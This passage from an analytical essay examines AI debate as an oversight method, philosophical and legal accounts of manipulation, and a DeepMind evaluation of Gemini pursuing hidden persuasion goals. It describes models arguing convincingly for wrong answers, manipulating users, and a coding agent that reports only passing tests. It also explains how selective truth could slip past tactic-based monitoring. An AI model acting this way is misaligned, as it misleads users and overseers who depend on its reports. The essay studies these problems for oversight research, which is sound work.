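Elasky and colleagues found that two conditions held only in the successful pairs. The critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In one of the failed pairs, the judge did its own checking in 82% of the correct verdicts it reached after a consultancy, but in only 31% of those it reached after a debate, where it mostly summarised the two sides. Neither condition held in either failed pair, so the experiment can't show which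 matters more. It also covered only five pairs.

They also found that nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message rather than from later rounds of argument. An overseer with a limited budget could therefore ask for one independent critique and skip the rest of the debate, at least where the judge can check the criticism against the work itself.

### What neither side will show

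A debater has a reason to reveal a fact only if doing so helps it win. Suppose two agents argue about which of two programs a company should release, and both programs have the same security hole. Neither agent gains by mentioning the hole, because it counts equally against both programs. The overseer could give them a reason to mention it by letting an agent argue that neither program is ready. Irving and colleagues' original proposal lets debaters choose their own answers, and even defend the same one, but most experiments assign each debater one of two answers.

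Both debaters can also miss a fact by accident. In many of these experiments they are copies of the same model, so if one tends to overlook a certain kind of security hole, the other probably will too. The judge may then take the opponent's silence as a sign that there is no hole.

A debater can't show with a single quotation that the captain never lies. The missing stroke of the 8 poses the same difficulty. The honest debater can challenge the other to quote the captain lying, which works if the judge draws the right conclusion when no such quotation appears. In Khan and colleagues' analysis, 14% of the debates that judges got wrong involved an answer that the story only implied.

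Debate also needs evidence that a debater can't fake. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the judge never sees the coin. Model judges became less accurate when Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the arguments, because the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. The judges were more accurate with the quotations alone than with both. A strong model may also make claims based on its training that it can't support with any document, and it isn't clear how a judge could check them.

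Finally, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes that an opponent who exposes a flaw helps the judge only if the judge recognises it as one. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges missed a clear argument from the honest debater in 38% of the debates they got wrong. In 25% of those debates, they stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

### When one debater is better than the other

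When two debaters are equally skilled, neither has an advantage in persuasion, so the judge's decision can depend more on the evidence. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) show what can happen when skill is unequal in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They had four models debate 145 questions without an agreed answer, such as whether to break a promise or break the law. Each model argued both sides, and another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was the judge. OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of its debates. Having the better side can't explain this, because o3 defended both sides equally often. An overseer who watches a strong model argue against a weak one may therefore learn mainly which model is stronger.

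When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured whoever spoke second in nearly every pairing, probably because the first speaker could not reply to the last argument. Having both sides write at the same time avoids this.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether models argue better for what they believe. They had asked each model for its view of each question several times and in different words, and kept only the questions that every model answered consistently. All four models won more often when they defended their own view. This would be good news for debate, since it suggests that a model is at a disadvantage when it argues against its own judgment.

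A simpler explanation is that the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, may share many opinions with the other models, in which case a model that defends its own view is usually also defending the judge's. The judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever model defended it. The models don't seem to have argued better for their own views. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing which side the model believed, it rated those against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant.

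The same experiment gives a reason to be careful about letting debaters choose their sides. When the researchers told the models that the judge held the opposite view, for example that the judge was a vindictive person who approved of vigilantism, the models often defended the judge's view instead of their own. The researchers always assigned the other side to an opponent. If both debaters were free to choose, they might both defend the judge's view, and the judge would again hear only one side.

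## Where philosophers, laboratories and the law draw the line at manipulation

An adviser can sometimes show only one side without doing anything wrong. A consultant who wants a company to keep its four-day week might give the manager the three favourable findings from the earlier example and none of the drawbacks. A primary school teacher might tell a class that dogs, cows and whales all give birth to live young, and leave out the platypus, which lays eggs, because it would only confuse the children.

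Both speakers said only true things and left out facts that pointed the other way. The children may even end up falsely believing that all mammals bear live young. Most people would still call the consultant manipulative and the teacher helpful, but it is hard to say why.

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that a developer who thinks of manipulation as hidden influence will look for different problems and build a different product than one who thinks of it as social pressure.

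### Four accounts of manipulation

Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define it as *hidden influence*, meaning influence that works in ways people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a surgeon who might steer patients toward an operation by mentioning its 90% survival rate instead of its 10% death rate. Patients can't resist an influence they haven't noticed, so the hidden-influence definition explains why manipulation seems to threaten people's control over their choices.

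But a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides nothing, and many people would call the nagging manipulative. Klenk adds the example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies. Buyers may know exactly what the agent is doing and still be swayed by it. Klenk also worries that the definition shifts responsibility to the victims, because it implies that the manipulation ends once they see through it.

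Another idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as well as people imagine. Ordinary manipulation rarely works like this, though, since someone who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought about it. A looser version counts every non-rational influence as manipulation, but that would include graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview.

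The philosopher Massimo Renzo's account of manipulation fits selected evidence better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Renzo thinks that manipulators exploit people's reasoning to make them respond badly to the reasons they have. The consultant in the example may get the desired answer because the manager reasons perfectly well from the three facts. Renzo's account still needs to specify which reasons count, for example those based on the manager's own interests or on everybody's.

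Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to cause *faulty mental states*. A belief is faulty if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't fit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something less relevant. Shakespeare's Iago is a clear example, since he fills Othello with false beliefs and baseless jealousy. The account doesn't explain nagging and peer pressure well, because they can succeed without causing any false belief or unsuitable emotion. Noggle has since widened it to include other mistakes, such as giving in against one's better judgement.

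Klenk proposes that manipulators are *indifferent* to whether the other person sees good reasons. They want to have an effect and choose whatever produces it. For example, a website owner may let software test several page designs and automatically keep the one that sells most, which may be one that makes a subscription very hard to cancel. The owner never planned to trick anybody but didn't care how the page got its results.

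Defining manipulation as influence that is indifferent to whether it gives people good reasons may be too broad. A job candidate who buys a smart suit chooses it for its effect, not to give the interviewer a good reason to hire them. Klenk acknowledges a bigger risk, that all generative AI might count as manipulative. The word would then be useless for telling good systems from bad ones.

None of these philosophers discusses the consultant or the teacher, but their accounts suggest the following answers.

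| Account | Consultant who picks true facts to win | Teacher who leaves out the platypus |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Manipulative, if the manager couldn't easily discover the selection | Manipulative, since the children don't know there is an exception |
| Bypassing reason | Not manipulative, since the manager thinks about the facts; manipulative in Renzo's version | Not manipulative, unless taking a teacher's word counts as bypassing reason |
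| Faulty mental states | Manipulative, if the consultant wants the manager to overlook something important | Manipulative, if the teacher wants the children to believe there are no exceptions |
| Indifference | Manipulative, even if the four-day week is a good idea | Not manipulative, since the teacher chose the examples to help the children understand |

Only Klenk's account clearly separates the two speakers as most people would, because it depends on why each of them chose those facts. The manager and the children can't see those reasons. An honest consultant who thought the same three findings were the most important would have given the manager an identical summary.

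Every summary has to leave something out, but the dishonest consultant would be wrong to use this as a defence for selecting material in order to win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence with the example of a crowded subway carriage. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle one of them to shove a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

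Calling something manipulation doesn't settle whether it is wrong. Few philosophers would object to an interrogator who manipulated a terrorist into revealing where a bomb was. So someone could accept that the teacher is mildly manipulative and still approve of the lesson. Some philosophers, including Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen, doubt that any strict definition could cover every case.

### Google DeepMind's evaluation

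AI developers need a definition of manipulation that they can measure, even though philosophers haven't agreed on one. In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), an evaluation of the company's model Gemini 3 Pro. They define manipulation as influence that deliberately gets around or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. They consider this harmful even when it fails, because it doesn't respect the person's right to think things through. They therefore measured how often the model used manipulative tactics (the *process*) separately from how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour (the *outcome*).

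The nine experiments had 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, and covered public policy, finance and health. Participants gave their opinion of a policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or said which of two food supplements they preferred. The researchers had made up the funds and the supplements.

About a third of the participants then read a set of cards on the subject. The others chatted with Gemini, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to put more money into the risky fund. In one version, its instructions called for particular manipulative tactics. In the other, they included the goal but prohibited inventing misinformation or deceiving anyone. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or staking part of their bonus on their investment plan.

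| Subject | How the model compared with the cards |
|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions were better at strengthening opinions, reversing them and getting people to sign a petition, with no clear difference between the versions |
| Finance | Both versions were better at strengthening opinions, reversing them and getting people to stake money; the version told to manipulate was the better of the two at strengthening them |
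| Health | The version told to manipulate was better at reversing opinions; the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening them |

Another language model checked Gemini's replies in the policy experiments for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for manipulation and in 8.8% when they didn't. The extra tactics made no clear difference to people's opinions about policy. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely than others to change people's minds. This is only a correlation, and Gemini may have used these appeals mostly on people who were already resisting.

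Results for participants in India also differed from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so tests in one country may not show what a model will do in another.

Akbulut and colleagues' definition could cover misleading people with selected truths, since a one-sided set of facts can misrepresent a subject. But leaving things out isn't one of the eight tactics in this evaluation, so a model that used none of them and picked true facts to suit its hidden goal would get a perfect score for process.

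The outcome measure would miss part of the effect too, because the cards were also one-sided. In the finance experiments, for example, each participant saw three cards in favour of one fund and three against the other. Comparing the model with the cards measures how much conversation adds to a one-sided selection, not how much the selection itself misleads people. The experiments also can't show whether participants' opinions became more accurate, because the funds and supplements didn't exist and the policy questions had no agreed answer.

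The version of Gemini that wasn't supposed to deceive anyone is a good example of the problem, much like the model that argued for conspiracy theories after researchers told it to be accurate. The checking model found none of the eight tactics in about 91% of this Gemini version's replies on policy, yet Gemini changed more minds than the cards did. It may have answered people's questions well, or it may have chosen what to tell them. The researchers could investigate this by giving another group balanced cards and telling some participants about the hidden goal before asking for their final opinion.

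### The European Union's ban

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems. The original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, such as images that flash by too quickly for people to notice. After amendments from the European Parliament, the final text also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

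Article 5(1)(a) applies to an AI system only if four things are true:

- It uses a subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive technique.
- The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
- It does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
- The decision causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

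Companies that break the ban risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission interprets each condition. They aren't binding, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*.

Suppose a search engine's AI summary praises the taste of raw milk and the small farms that sell it, but doesn't mention the risk of infection. A parent reads the summary and starts giving raw milk to a young child.

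The summary could count as a deceptive technique even if every sentence is true. Under the guidelines, such techniques include presenting misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. The guidelines also cite a ruling under EU consumer law that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts people's decisions. They are more lenient toward a system that misleads people only incidentally if its provider has warned users and added safeguards, but not if the system is used in a sensitive area such as health, where serious harm is likely.

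Distorted behaviour would be harder to establish. A regulator would only have to prove that the summary was likely to have a substantial effect on what people do, not that it had already had one. But in the search experiment by Xu and colleagues, summaries of benefits improved people's attitudes without clearly changing their intentions.

The easiest part of the case is showing that the summary impaired the decision. The Commission says an informed decision requires knowing the options and their risks and benefits, and this summary omits the main risk. The search company could reply that the pages linked below the summary mention it, although few people open them.

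The last condition is significant harm. A bruise wouldn't count, but an infection from raw milk can permanently damage a child's kidneys. The guidelines give particular weight to harm that is lasting or that affects children or large numbers of people. But the harm must also be reasonably likely, and most people who drink raw milk don't become seriously ill.

A single slanted summary would therefore probably not break the ban, especially since the Commission wants regulators to interpret the prohibitions narrowly. The case would be stronger against a company that knew its summaries regularly left out serious health risks and did nothing. The consultant's summary of the four-day week would almost certainly be legal under this article, even if an AI system had written it, because the likely harm is too small.

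Consumer law may be more useful against selective truth. Under an EU rule reproduced in Deceptive Patterns' *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive*, a commercial practice can be misleading "even if the information is factually correct", but only if it is likely to deceive the average consumer into a purchase or similar decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Unlike the AI Act, the rule doesn't require significant harm. An online shop that left bad reviews out of its AI summaries might break it, but a summary that isn't used to sell anything might fall outside it.

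The AI Act's ban has applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2025. About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action under the Act's prohibitions. It is therefore uncertain how a regulator or court would treat a summary like this one.

### Does an AI system need to intend it?

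People usually think of manipulation as intentional, and it is debatable whether AI systems have intentions in that sense. The AI Act largely avoids this question by covering a technique's effect as well as its aim. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the ban applies even if no human intended the system to manipulate anyone. One of their examples is a system that learns manipulative techniques because they earn better ratings from people during training. Wen and colleagues' reading model learned to argue more convincingly for wrong answers in much the same way.

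People may be able to manipulate others without consciously intending to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Kate Manne's story of Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make the relatives feel guilty. Joan doesn't consciously intend this, but her gifts still seem manipulative. Young children also manipulate their parents before they can form the complicated plans that some definitions of manipulation require.

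The encyclopedia lists several positions on software that learns to influence people. One is that manipulation never requires a state of mind. Another is that it always does, so software can't manipulate. Others are that software manipulates only in a looser sense, or that its designers are responsible because they didn't take enough care.

Klenk suggests looking at the function of an influence instead of the intention behind it. The function of a "watch next video" button is to keep people watching, not to give them good reasons to watch, so it can be manipulative even though it has no intentions. For a chatbot, the function could be identified from what its training rewarded. If raters rewarded arguments for sounding convincing, the function of those arguments is to sound convincing.

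This is a sensible approach for an overseer, who can examine a system's training and behaviour more easily than its intentions. Intentions may still help to predict what the system will do next. If developers train a model to stop leaving out failed tests, it may become honest if the omissions were only a bad habit, but a model that was pursuing approval would probably look for another way to get it.

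### Three tests for telling teaching from manipulation

A user who suspects that an AI system has slanted its evidence needs a more practical check than a definition of manipulation. At least three checks are possible, and each gets some cases wrong.

The *disclosure test* is whether a belief would survive if the receiver learned the selection rule. It adapts a remark by Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Strudler considers an influence on someone's behaviour manipulative if it works "only because the person is unaware" of how it works.

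The coding agent that picked two passes from ten tests does not meet this standard. A user who took the passes at face value would be 76% confident, and learning the agent's rule for choosing results would lower that to 50%. If the agent had chosen results as a helpful teacher would, learning its rule would have raised the user's confidence to 99.9%.

But the test is too strict on the teacher who left out the platypus. Children who learned that their teacher skips the exceptions should stop believing that all mammals bear live young. The test can also be too lenient on a manipulator, because people don't always see what a selection rule implies. In the numbers game, receivers who learned how often senders disclosed each number didn't guess any better. So it is safer to ask what a careful reasoner would believe after learning the rule.

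The *contrary-evidence test* checks whether the sender would have shown evidence against its conclusion if there had been any. It simplifies a comparison that Klenk proposes between what a system showed a user and what it would have shown if it had aimed to reveal reasons to that user.

This is hard to find out about a human consultant but easy to test in an AI system. Someone could take the report on the four-day week, add a finding that the company lost its largest customer because of the trial, and ask for a new summary. If the new summary still contains only good news, the manager could not have inferred from the first summary that there was no bad news. The tester should repeat this with several reports and different kinds of bad news, since a system may miss one finding by accident.

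This test gives the wrong result when applied to each debater separately. Each one hides evidence that would help the other side and so fails, but a judge who hears both often reaches a better answer. The test therefore has to apply to the whole procedure. A system could also pass the test without informing the manager, by mentioning the lost customer on page 40 of a report the manager won't finish.

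The teacher also fails the simple version of the test, because the teacher didn't mention the platypus. Klenk's fuller version allows for the age of the children, who may understand mammals better without hearing about the platypus. Someone then has to decide what a given user needs to know, and people often disagree about that.

The *accuracy test* is whether receivers' beliefs become more accurate over many cases. This test is a new suggestion and does not come from the literature on manipulation, though experiments on debate and explanations also measure accuracy. The teacher passes easily, because children who learn that mammals bear live young will be right about every living mammal except the platypus and the four species of echidna.

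The coding agent fails because its true reports leave a user who takes them at face value worse informed than no reports would. Suppose half of all programs are good. A user who sees no report and stays at 50% has an average squared gap of 0.25 between belief and truth. For a user who takes two passes at face value every time, the average is about 0.32.

A manipulator can pass this test if the conclusion happens to be true. For example, a chatbot could persuade people to trust a safe vaccine by inventing stories about children who died without it. Their beliefs about the vaccine would become more accurate, even though the chatbot had lied to them and frightened them. An honest summariser can fail the test by faithfully reporting studies that later turn out to be wrong.

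Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor also passes the accuracy test, although the judge's more accurate beliefs don't lead to fewer wrong verdicts. An overseer who uses this test should therefore count correct decisions as well as accurate beliefs.
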